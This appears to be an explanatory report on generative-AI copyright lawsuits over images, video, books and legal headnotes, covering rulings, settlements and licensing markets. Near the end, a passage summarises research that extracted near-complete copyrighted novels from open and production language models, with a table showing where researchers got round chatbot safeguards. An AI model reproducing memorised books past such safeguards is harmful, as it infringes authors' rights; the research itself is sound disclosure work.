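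That remark came in a ruling that the studios needn't disclose the prompts they tried but left out of their complaints. Tushnet (2026) objects in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* that this makes it harder to find out how much effort it took to produce an infringing picture. If the studios' lawyers failed often before they succeeded, Midjourney's service would look less like a copying machine.

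### The artists' long wait

Three illustrators, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art-sharing site DeviantArt in January 2023. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of their claims that October, according to Locke Lord's *Generative AI and Copyright Infringement* (2023). They tried again with seven more artists and added the AI company Runway as a defendant. In August 2024 Orrick let all their copyright claims proceed. One of their lawyers, Matthew Butterick, wrote in *The end of the beginning* that the ruling "only means we get to start" after a pause of more than 18 months.

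Orrick also found it plausible that an image generator is itself an infringing copy of the works it was trained on. According to the New York University law journal JIPEL, he said the theory would depend on whether the systems contain the artists' works in some form. If the theory succeeded, anyone who distributed the model would be distributing copies of the artists' work, and output filters would not be a defence.

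The artists have struggled to work out what the companies copied. In a *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), they reported that Stability AI had given them about 100 terabytes of training data in more than 260,000 files, with no index and no explanation of which files had trained which model. Stability AI replied that it keeps the data that way itself. The artists also had trouble finding a qualified machine-learning expert willing to testify. By then the eight remaining plaintiffs had handed over 180,368 pages, almost nine times as many as Stability AI.

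The plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose pictures the companies trained on, which they believe is millions of people. The companies will argue that the individual cases differ too much for a single trial. If Judge Orrick agrees, eight people will be left suing over their own pictures, and the threat of large damages will mostly disappear.

The trial was once due to begin in September 2026. Instead, that month Orrick postponed the hearing on class certification and fair use to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). He has set no trial date. The artists will have waited four years and eight months for that hearing, and Midjourney has meanwhile gone from version 4 of its image model to version 8.

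### Getty Images and the model as a copy

The picture agency Getty Images has far more money and many more works than any illustrator, but it has not got much further in court. It sued Stability AI in London in January 2023, claiming that the company had infringed Getty's copyright by training Stable Diffusion on its photographs, by generating pictures that reproduced them, and by bringing the model into the UK.

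Getty withdrew the training claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, as Tobitt (2025) reported for the trade publication Press Gazette. UK copyright law covers copying in the UK, so the claim depended on where the computers were. Getty also dropped its claim over outputs. By then, according to the judgment, Stability AI had blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples, which gave Getty much of what it could have won.

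That left the claim over importing the model. UK law treats an imported article as an "infringing copy" if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article. According to Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty did not argue that the model contained any copies. If the argument had succeeded, a developer could not have avoided UK law by training abroad and then offering the model to British users.

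On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's argument that Stability AI's model was an infringing copy. She found that the model's weights, or parameters, had never contained or stored Getty's photographs, and ruled that something that has never contained a copy cannot be an infringing copy (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). A week later, in a case about song lyrics, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models did contain the lyrics they had memorised.

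Getty's one success was over visible watermarks. The judge found a limited infringement of its trade marks because some early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced pictures with a garbled Getty or iStock watermark.

In December 2025 she allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", saying the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. She refused Stability AI permission to appeal over the trade marks (Popple and Acton, 2026). Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* lists Getty's appeal as pending.

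Getty is also suing Stability AI in California, where the location of the training is less likely to defeat the claim. *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) lists a July 2027 hearing that could decide the case without a trial, and a January 2028 trial date.

Other photograph companies are still bringing training claims. Evox Productions, which photographs cars, sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt in July 2026 over at least 100,000 pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. If a court counted each picture as a separate registered work, the minimum award would be $75 million. A company with a large, well-documented catalogue can therefore pose a legal threat to AI developers, though most image owners do not.

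### The studios against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney on 11 June 2025. Warner Bros. followed on 4 September over characters including Batman, Bugs Bunny and Scooby-Doo, and the court combined the cases. Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes the service as "a virtual vending machine" for copies of their works.

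The studios say that before suing they asked Midjourney to reject prompts requesting their characters and to check finished pictures for those characters. They argue that this would be easy, since Midjourney already blocks violence and nudity, and other AI services had adopted such measures for copyright. If they are right about the other services, some developers were restricting characters before any Hollywood studio had gone to court.

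Statutory damages are a weaker threat to Midjourney than to Suno. Courts make only one award per work, so a list of 150 films and series would bring at most $22.5 million, whereas Midjourney made $300 million in 2024, according to the studios. The studios can instead claim Midjourney's profits from the infringement, and they could ask for an order to stop it. That order would do the most damage if it covered the models as well as the pictures.

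Midjourney has changed little in response. It launched its video feature after Disney and Universal sued. In Disney, Universal and Midjourney's *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the studios say that Midjourney at first refused to animate some images of their characters, removed the block after about two months, and never restricted still images. They now cite the temporary block as proof that Midjourney could stop infringing. A developer being sued may therefore hesitate to add a filter, because the plaintiff can present it as an admission.

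Midjourney says that training on billions of public images is fair use, that many pictures of characters are fan art or commentary, and that the studios never used its procedure for reporting infringing images. It also says the studios' own employees and contractors use its service. In July 2026 it asked the court to make the studios reveal more about their use of AI (Moon, 2026, *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court*). The magistrate judge had limited the required disclosure mostly to images and videos intended for consumers.

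The studios are getting better evidence about training than the artists did. Under an order of 29 September 2026, Midjourney must copy all the image and video data used for versions 4 to 8, and for its video model, into storage that the studios' lawyers control. A named person must swear that nothing is missing, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). In June 2025, a magistrate judge refused to give the artists any of Midjourney's training data from outside the LAION collections, because they had built their copyright claims around LAION. The studios could start from the pictures Midjourney produced, so they didn't need to know where it got its data to sue.

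### Filters and permissions

Developers can restrict recognisable characters in several ways.

| Control | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt blocking | Software refuses requests that mention a listed character | Users can describe the character without naming it |
| Output filter | A separate model compares each finished picture or video with known characters and withholds matches | It misses characters it has no examples of, and can stop lawful parodies |
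| Character permissions | The service records which characters users may generate and on what terms | It needs a prompt block or output filter to enforce the terms |
| Exclusion from training | The developer removes pictures of the character before training | It is expensive once a model exists, and fan art can slip through |

Prompt blocks, output filters and permissions act on the service around the model. They do not change the parameters that let it draw Darth Vader, so the developer can restore the capability by switching off the control. Midjourney, for example, ended its two-month block on animating characters without needing to train a new model. These controls also offer little protection once a developer publishes a model's parameters, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion, because anyone with a suitable computer can then run the model without them.

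Output filters also protect famous owners best. A filter can recognise Spider-Man because there are plenty of pictures to compare against, but it is unlikely to recognise the hero of a little-read webcomic. Some developers have still gone further for illustrators than copyright requires. In 2023 OpenAI designed its image generator DALL-E 3 to decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. When it released a later generator in 2025, it still allowed users to imitate broader studio styles.

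### Sora and the Disney deal

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported the day before that characters could appear in users' videos unless rights-holders opted out. Under such a rule, rights-holders have to find out about the service and opt out to keep their characters from being used.

The Sora app quickly filled with other companies' characters. On 3 October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on his blog that owners would get "more granular control" over them, similar to the opt-in rule that Sora already applied to real people's likenesses. Under the new default, OpenAI was responsible for keeping a character out until its owner agreed.

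OpenAI made this change within days, before any studio had sued over Sora. It knew it could be sued, because Disney and Universal had sued Midjourney less than four months earlier. It also wanted studios as partners, and seeking licences from them gave it good reason to give way quickly. OpenAI changed what users could generate but announced no change to the training data.

On 11 December 2025 Disney announced a three-year agreement to let Sora users generate hundreds of its characters and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *Disney Says It Will Find Ways to Peddle Slop Elsewhere* (2026). The deal was entirely in stock warrants (rights to buy shares), with no cash licence fee, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026).

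The partnership lasted barely three months. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora and that the two companies were winding down their agreement. OpenAI closed the app in April, and access for other developers was due to end in September. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company wanted to spend its resources on more profitable work. In Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*, Traube, a lawyer at the firm, also pointed to business reasons and suggested the companies may never have agreed final terms for the investment.

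Copyright restrictions may still have made Sora less attractive. ScreenHub's *Disney exits major deal with OpenAI following sudden closure of Sora* attributes much of the app's early popularity to weak copyright protection, which let users post large numbers of superhero videos. But fear of a lawsuit is a poor explanation for the shutdown, because OpenAI then had a licence from Disney, one of the most litigious rights-holders.

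### Seedance 2.0 and its postponed launch

The clearest case of studios changing a release is Seedance 2.0, a video generator that ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, launched in China in February 2026. Users soon shared realistic clips of a fight between Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise and of a lightsaber duel between Darth Vader and Deadpool. Disney and Paramount Skydance sent letters demanding that ByteDance stop. By 16 February it had promised to block famous characters and imitations of celebrities, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026).

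Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony Pictures sent letters too. The studios' trade group, the Motion Picture Association, then wrote that it needed "far more than general statements", according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

In mid-March ByteDance suspended the planned global launch of Seedance 2.0 while engineers added safeguards against further infringement. CnTechPost's *ByteDance suspends global launch of Seedance 2.0 amid Hollywood copyright clash* (2026) attributes this to the technology news site The Information, which cited two people familiar with the matter. ByteDance limited business customers to content distributed within China and reportedly demanded a minimum commitment of 10 million yuan (about $1.45 million), according to The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve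 global launch*.

ByteDance had the model ready but held it back in the markets where Hollywood could most easily sue. Technical difficulty and weak demand can't explain the difference between markets, although the account of ByteDance's motives depends on anonymous sources. The studios got this result with letters alone. ByteDance had good reason to expect them to follow up with a lawsuit, since Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. had already sued another Chinese video developer, MiniMax, in September 2025. MiniMax asked a California court to dismiss that case in April 2026, according to Law360's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. et al v. Minimax et al*.

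The suspension delayed a release, but there is no sign that it altered the model's training. Although Disney accused ByteDance of using a pirated library of its characters, the reported remedy was a set of safeguards.

### Adobe Firefly

Unlike Midjourney, Adobe trained its image generator, Firefly, on stock and openly licensed pictures, which let it advertise the tool as safe for commercial use. Adobe introduced Firefly in March 2023 and later offered to cover some business customers' legal costs if someone sued over a picture it had made. Stock libraries normally refuse pictures of other companies' characters, so Firefly should have learned much less about Darth Vader.

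Firefly weakens Midjourney's claim in court that every leading image generator had to train on billions of public images and that no market exists for the necessary data. It also shows that fear of lawsuits can create demand, because a large advertiser may pay extra for a tool that is unlikely to get it sued. Few start-ups, however, could have made the same choice as Adobe.

Firefly was not completely independent of scraped data. Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that about 5% of its training images were AI-generated, some by Midjourney, because contributors had uploaded such pictures to Adobe's library. This is a milder version of the indirect route that the record labels accuse Suno of using. In 2025 Adobe began offering image models from Google, OpenAI and others inside the Firefly app, so customers who cared less about where the training data came from could use those instead.

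### Was image generation held back?

There is little evidence that lawsuits held back image generation. Stability AI and Midjourney trained on scraped pictures and released their products in 2022, before anyone sued them. Midjourney kept releasing new models after artists and three of the world's largest film companies sued it. If illustrators had been as well placed to sue as record labels, Stability AI might have licensed pictures as it licensed songs.

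Studios have had more effect on releases than on training. OpenAI changed which characters Sora users could generate, and ByteDance postponed a launch, but neither company is known to have retrained a model without the studios' films. Filters are much cheaper than retraining, and they address the infringement that studios can most easily prove. They also leave nearly all of a model's uses unaffected, since most users don't need images of the studios' characters.

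The Midjourney case could still affect training. If the studios win only on outputs, Midjourney could probably comply by adding a filter. If they also win on training, they could ask the court to make it stop using models that learned from their films, and their lawyers will have the data to show which ones did. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, has said that they want only to end the copying, not to stop AI technology or even close Midjourney (Сизов, 2026, *Midjourney*). A settlement on those terms would probably look like Sora's character permissions and leave the models unchanged.

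## Books: power that came from how the copies were obtained

Book authors are about as scattered as the illustrators who sued Midjourney. Most own a few titles, and hardly any could pay for a long case. Three writers sued Anthropic in August 2024 and had the outline of a $1.5 billion settlement a year later, while the illustrators, who had sued 19 months earlier, were still arguing over evidence. The writers lost on the main question, whether a developer may train on books without permission. They got the settlement because Anthropic had taken millions of books from pirate libraries, and because those libraries' catalogues made it practical to sue on behalf of hundreds of thousands of owners.

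### What Anthropic copied

Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the copying. He was deciding whether Anthropic could win without a trial, so he accepted the authors' version of the facts. In early 2021 an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Anthropic could have bought many of these books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog".

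Anthropic kept everything in a central library, including books it had decided not to train on. Engineers copied selections from the library and tested which mixtures produced better models. Over time the company became "not so gung ho" about training on the pirated books "for legal reasons", but it didn't delete them. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences, let the conversations lapse, and instead bought millions of printed books in bulk, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

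### Why training was fair and the library was not

On 23 June 2025, Alsup ruled separately on three sets of copies. He found that the training copies were fair use because the training was "exceedingly transformative", and compared it to a person reading widely and then writing something new. The authors argued that AI would flood the market with competing books, but Alsup thought this was no different from complaining that schools teach children to write well. He also refused to count lost licence fees for training, because he didn't think copyright entitled authors to that market.

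The scanned copies were fair use for the narrower reason that Anthropic had bought each printed book, destroyed it, and replaced it with one digital copy that it didn't share outside the company.

Alsup ruled that the pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic argued that the downloads were a step towards training, so the fairness of the training should cover them. Alsup answered that keeping a permanent library for any future purpose was a separate use, and that each pirated copy replaced one the company could have bought. He also doubted that any developer could justify pirating a book that was on sale, even one that trained on it immediately and then deleted it, but he didn't rest the decision on that view. He ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the damages. He wrote that buying the same book later would not absolve Anthropic, though it might reduce the damages.

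The ruling gave authors almost no control over future training. A developer could buy a second-hand paperback, scan it and train on it without paying the author. The remaining claim concerned how Anthropic had obtained copies in the past.

### From six books to nearly half a million

At that point the most a court could award the three writers in statutory damages was $900,000, because Anthropic had pirated only six of their books. Their lawyers later valued their own time on the case, including work still to come, at about $27 million. Even an author with sixty books could not sensibly spend that much on a lawsuit.

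The writers' leverage therefore depended on whether Alsup would let them represent other owners. Anthropic objected that it would be unmanageable to work out which books it had taken and who owned each one. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Alsup answered this objection by relying on the pirates' records. Along with the LibGen files, Anthropic's co-founder had downloaded a catalogue that listed each book's title, author and ISBN, the number that identifies an edition. It also listed each file's hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, which anyone can recompute to check that a file is the one listed. The lawyers could use an ISBN to find the copyright registration and the owner's name.

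Anthropic had itself used the same kind of information, including to remove duplicates, which make a model memorise a text and perform less well. Anthropic's expert listed errors in LibGen, about one for every 400 books, and Alsup thought a jury could handle them.

He certified a class for LibGen and PiLiMi on 17 July 2025 but refused one for Books3, which came with much less information about each book. Whether an author could join the case therefore depended partly on how well the pirated copies were labelled. The class was also limited to books with an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. Their owners had to have registered them within five years of publication, and also either before Anthropic downloaded them or within three months of publication. This registration made statutory damages available to every member. After the lawyers applied these conditions and removed duplicates, about seven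 million files were reduced to 482,460 works.

The two sides disagreed about whether authors needed a class action. According to the Daily Journal's *Judge certifies class against Anthropic for copyright infringement*, one of Anthropic's lawyers argued that statutory damages exist "to give litigation value to each individual case". Alsup replied that without a class action "there will likely be no action at all", as the law firm Benesch reported in *Judge Certifies Authors’ Copyright Class Action Against Anthropic* (2025). Some authors and publishers have since left the class and sued Anthropic separately, which seems to support the company's argument, although they sued after the class lawyers had already uncovered the downloads.

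Anthropic also argued against certifying a class because the possible damages were too large. JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy* (2025) reports that Alsup rejected this argument, following appeals court precedent. On the final list of works, damages would have totalled $362 million at the ordinary minimum of $750 per work and $72 billion at the maximum for wilful infringement. Certification raised n, the number of works at stake in the earlier formula, from six to hundreds of thousands, although Anthropic's conduct was the same.

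Anthropic had until 1 August to hand over the titles and ISBNs of the pirated books, according to Publishers Weekly's *Judge rules class action suit against Anthropic can proceed* (2025). It asked the Ninth Circuit to review the certification, arguing that Alsup had rushed to approve a class of nearly seven million potential claimants (Law360's *Anthropic Asks 9th Circ. To Review Authors' Class Cert* (2025)). The two sides agreed to settle less than six weeks after certification, before the appeals court had decided. A trial on damages had been due in December.

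### What $1.5 billion bought

Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025 and then retired. His successor, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic pays about $3,000 per work before costs are deducted, and authors and publishers divide the money. The payment is four times the ordinary statutory minimum and about 2% of the maximum. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls the settlement the largest known in a US copyright case.

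The lawyers asked for $187.5 million and received just over $101 million, or about $210 per book. That fee came out of the settlement, so no author had to contribute in advance, which avoided the obstacle Olson described.

Under the settlement, Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. It gets a release only for its past copying of the listed books, up to 25 August 2025, and no licence for future use. Authors can still sue over anything Claude generates. Some objectors wanted the company to delete its models, credit its sources or stop training on scanned books, but Martínez-Olguín said these requests went beyond the settlement. She also refused to add books belonging to several Italian publishers and other owners outside the class, who can still bring their own cases.

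In the agreement, Anthropic also states that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any model it released commercially. This is the company's own account, not a court finding, and it doesn't mention Books3. Alsup had written that Anthropic trained models on parts of all three collections, but both statements could be true if Anthropic never commercially released the models it trained on LibGen and PiLiMi. If Anthropic's account is right, it paid $1.5 billion over books it didn't use to train any of its commercial models.

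The settlement also ended the authors' chance to appeal against the fair use ruling. Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, told Reuters that the ruling "remains the law today". No higher court has overturned it, but a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other judges, as another case had already shown.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same federal court, decided a suit over Meta's Llama models brought by the novelist Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and eleven other authors. Meta had also taken books from LibGen, but Chhabria treated the downloads as part of the training and found for Meta on that basis. He left open only a separate claim that Meta had passed pieces of the books to other people while torrenting them. No judge had certified a class, so the ruling covered only the thirteen plaintiffs.

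If Chhabria had heard the Anthropic case, the authors might have received nothing. The $1.5 billion therefore depended on the catalogues and on one judge's decision to treat the library as a separate use.

Chhabria was much more sympathetic than Alsup to the authors' complaint about competition. Dorrell's *The AI copyright question has no easy answers* quotes his objection to the comparison with schoolchildren, which was that one person can use a model to produce countless competing works with very little time or creativity. Chhabria expected that authors who proved such market dilution would often win on fair use. He ruled for Meta because these plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments" and offered hardly any evidence.

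To prove this market harm, an author would have to show that a model can write saleable books of the same kind, that readers buy them in place of human ones, and that training on authors' books made the losses worse. Chhabria thought the harm would vary. Generated romances and spy novels might take many sales from human ones, while a famous novelist might lose few sales and an unknown one might never get noticed among the generated books.

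The Copyright Alliance told Dorrell that the opinion was practically a roadmap for future plaintiffs. Andres Guadamuz, a legal scholar at the University of Sussex, doubts that dilution will dominate future cases, because copyright isn't meant to protect creators from competition. The two judges disagree mainly on this point, since Alsup counted only the harm done by copies, while Chhabria counted the harm done by a product that copying made possible.

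A dilution claim would be far more valuable to authors than an acquisition claim, because it would also apply to books that a developer had bought. But it would be harder to use in a class action, because lost sales differ by genre and author, whereas Anthropic treated every book on the list the same way.

The Meta case also produced rare evidence of why a developer chose its data. Court filings show that Meta's staff approached publishers about licences but stopped in about April 2023, and Meta kept the books. The plaintiffs' lawyers quoted a message in which an employee warned that if Meta licensed even one book, it couldn't rely on its fair use strategy. The worry was that a licence would help prove that a market for licences existed. A Meta manager gave other reasons in testimony: publishers were slow to respond, and many fiction publishers said they didn't hold the rights Meta wanted.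 Both explanations may be true, and the lawyers naturally chose the most damaging messages. Still, the employee's message suggests that the prospect of a lawsuit can make a developer less willing to pay for licences.

### Published lists become evidence

An independent programmer released Books3 in 2020 so that small developers could train on the sort of data that large companies had. It became part of the Pile, a public collection of training text. In August 2023 the site hosting Books3 removed it after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group, and the following month *The Atlantic* published a tool that let authors search it for their own names. The removal couldn't affect companies that already had a copy, such as Anthropic, which had held one since 2021.

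When Meta described its first LLaMA model in February 2023, it named Books3 as a source of training data. Kadrey and his co-plaintiffs built their complaint on that disclosure. According to the Pile's documentation, Books3 came from a pirate site, and the plaintiffs could find their own titles in Books3. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it said only that the training data came from publicly available sources and not from Meta's own products.

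The Anthropic case shows that disclosing one dataset can lead a company to pay over others it did not disclose. The plaintiffs first sued over Books3, which they knew about because Anthropic had acknowledged training on the Pile. Discovery then revealed far larger downloads from LibGen and PiLiMi, and Anthropic paid the settlement over those downloads.

Lawsuits aren't the only cause of the secrecy. OpenAI listed GPT-3's training datasets in 2020 but gave no such list for GPT-4 in March 2023. It cited competition and safety, and authors didn't sue it until that summer. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores leading developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in 2025, when training data was among the areas where companies were most opaque. The scores cover many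 other subjects, and the researchers changed some of the questions, so they don't measure the effect of lawsuits. The average also rose in 2024 while suits were multiplying, which counts against a simple link between lawsuits and secrecy.

Secrecy also hurt Anthropic in court. The company gave the authors a spreadsheet of what had gone into its training mixtures and then took it back, and it told them it couldn't count all its copies. Alsup held these gaps against the company when he considered its fair use defence.

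### What models remember of the books

Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised the authors' books almost word for word. This didn't change his ruling, because the authors didn't allege that Claude had ever shown users infringing text, and filters screened its output before it reached them. He added that infringing outputs would make it a different case. Two sets of experiments are relevant to whether someone could bring such a case.

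Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose parameters anyone can download on 200 books from Books3. They took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the chance that it would produce the next 50 exactly. That chance is the product of the chances of each token, so a model that was 90% sure of every token would produce all 50 correctly only about 0.5% of the time. They counted a passage as memorised if the chance was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They repeated the test every ten characters through each book, which meant about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

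Most models had memorised little of most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given just the opening words of the Harry Potter novel, it reproduced nearly the entire book.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this, so *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots in August and September 2025. The study measured how much of a book could be extracted in long, nearly verbatim stretches. The table gives the most extracted from the first Harry Potter novel.

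| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Did the researchers have to get round safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking. The team also focused on books that Llama had already memorised. Most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books produced 10% of the text or less, although Claude produced nearly all the text of two. The researchers told the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing.

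These results matter in court because a book that comes out of a model is a copy, and developers will find it hard to call word-for-word reproduction transformative. Judges may also ask how much effort the copying took. An ordinary request that yields most of a novel is much worse for a developer than an attack few customers would attempt. A memorised book also gives its owner evidence for the theory that the model itself is an infringing copy. Cooper and colleagues point out that this matters most for developers who publish their models' parameters.

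Memorisation is also uneven, which helps developers. Cooper and colleagues note that this complicates class actions, since a model may contain one plaintiff's novel and nothing of another's. J. K. Rowling could make a strong claim, but she could sue on her own. Buying books doesn't solve developers' memorisation problem, because a model can memorise a purchased copy as well as a pirated one.

### Source or capability?

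Lawsuits over books have so far changed where developers get their data more than what their models can do. The evidence that legal risk led Anthropic to change its source of books is unusually direct, because its own staff gave legal reasons for their doubts about pirated copies. The company began looking for another source six months before authors sued it, but authors had already sued OpenAI and Meta by then, so Anthropic was probably responding to the threat of a lawsuit.

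Changing the source affected Anthropic's models for a time. According to the *Order on Class Certification*, they took a "performance hit" when the company stopped training on pirated books, and it bought books partly to recover. If the loss was serious, the threat of lawsuits may have delayed better models, though nobody outside Anthropic can say by how long. Still, Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 and seven more versions by the time of Alsup's ruling. Meta faced much the same risk, trained on pirated books anyway, and won.

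Buying and scanning books, the legal substitute, was cheap for a company of Anthropic's size. At an assumed $20 a book, all 482,460 works in the settlement would have cost less than $10 million. A university or a small start-up would struggle more to buy and scan millions of books, and Books3, the free alternative, is no longer openly available. The same lawsuits may therefore have put a capability out of reach for these smaller developers.

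Alsup also accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books, by paying staff writers for examples of good prose and spending more on computing. So even if authors won their claims over training, they would have limited power to block a capability. But a ruling that adopted Chhabria's view of dilution would make purchased books as risky to train on as pirated ones, and developers would have to choose between paying authors and paying for staff writers and extra computing.

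## News and legal databases: power that rests on a licensing market

Judge Alsup did not count book authors' lost licence fees as market harm. Publishers of news and legal databases are better placed to argue that a market for training licences exists. AI companies already pay some news publishers for the kind of material that other companies have taken for free. If judges count the lost fees as market harm, each licence one developer buys makes it harder for the next to defend unlicensed copying.

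### The circularity objection

Suppose a newspaper licenses its archive to one developer for $10 million, and a second developer copies it without paying. The newspaper seems to have lost a sale, since the first developer paid that price.

The objection is that this reasoning is circular. The second developer owed a fee only if it needed permission, which is what the court has to decide. If the training was fair use, the newspaper had no more right to the $10 million than to a fee from a critic who quotes an article. Every fair use defendant has gone without a licence, so if the missing fee counted as harm, the fourth factor would always go against the defendant.

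The federal appeals court in New York faced this problem in a 1994 case about Texaco scientists who photocopied journal articles. It ruled that lost fees count only in markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Publishers had already set up a clearing house that sold photocopying permissions, so Texaco lost. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the market would develop only if courts rejected the fair use defence.

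In 2006 the same court limited the argument by holding that a copyright owner could not claim lost licence fees for a transformative use, even if other people had paid for similar uses. In that case, a publisher had printed small images of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead without a licence. Judge Chhabria reasoned the same way in the Meta case, where he did not count the authors' lost training fees as harm.

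Lost licence fees therefore matter most when the judge already thinks the defendant used the work for much the same purpose as its owner. In its May 2025 guidance, the US Copyright Office gave more weight to whether licensing is practical. It thought unlicensed training would be harder to defend where owners offer licences that meet developers' needs, and easier where licensing isn't feasible. That approach favours owners who are few and organised.

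### How Ross built its search tool

Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence is the first appeals court decision to apply these ideas to AI training. Thomson Reuters's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court decision, for its database Westlaw. Anyone may copy the decisions themselves. Ross wanted to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from decisions. Ross asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

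Ross then bought about 25,000 training memos from a company called LegalEase. According to Montgomery-Reeves, each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from decisions, which the writers had labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant as answers. The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw linked to the headnote. Ross converted the memos into training data, from which its software learned to recognise which passages answer which questions. Ross's customers never saw a headnote, only text from some ten million court decisions.

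Ross copied a tiny fraction of Westlaw's headnotes. In its petition to the appeals court, ROSS Intelligence (2025) put its use at 0.076% of more than 28 million headnotes, or about 21,000. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, ruled on a much smaller batch that Ross's own expert had found closer to the memos than to the decisions. Bibas compared the texts one by one and found that Ross infringed 2,243 headnotes, under 0.01% of the collection. He left most of the others for trial.

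### A market in which the owner refused to sell

Bibas decided the fair use defence in February 2025. He found that the nature of the work favoured Ross, because headnotes are less creative than novels, and that the amount used did too, because Ross showed no headnotes to the public. But he found that the purpose of the use favoured Thomson Reuters. Courts had previously allowed companies to copy software as an intermediate step towards a new product, but Bibas thought those companies had needed to copy, whereas Ross could have hired LegalEase to write original questions.

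Market harm, which Bibas considered the most important factor, also favoured Thomson Reuters. Ross meant to replace Westlaw, and Bibas could have decided the factor on that alone. He added that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", whether or not Thomson Reuters had used its headnotes to train AI. In his view, Ross had to prove that no such market existed, and it hadn't.

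The owner had refused to sell Ross a licence, which makes this a hard case for anyone who thinks the circularity problem is solved. One answer is that copyright allows an owner to keep a market for itself, and another is that Bibas didn't need to rely on a licensing market. The law professor Matthew Sag criticised Bibas for ranking the fourth factor above the others, but in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) he also allowed that the finding might be reasonable, since Ross had set out to build a substitute.

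On appeal, owners of other kinds of work made the broader argument. In a brief supporting Thomson Reuters, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity argued that Ross had undermined an established market for training data. Newer legal search companies supported Ross in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025). At the hearing in June 2026, Montgomery-Reeves asked whether Thomson Reuters had trained on its own headnotes. In the transcript filed with the Third Circuit (2026), Ross's lawyer says that fair use is "not a market protection system".

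The Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) quotes the court's finding that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing". The judges noted that Thomson Reuters already trained its own AI products on headnotes, and they held that the lack of outside licensees didn't disprove the market.

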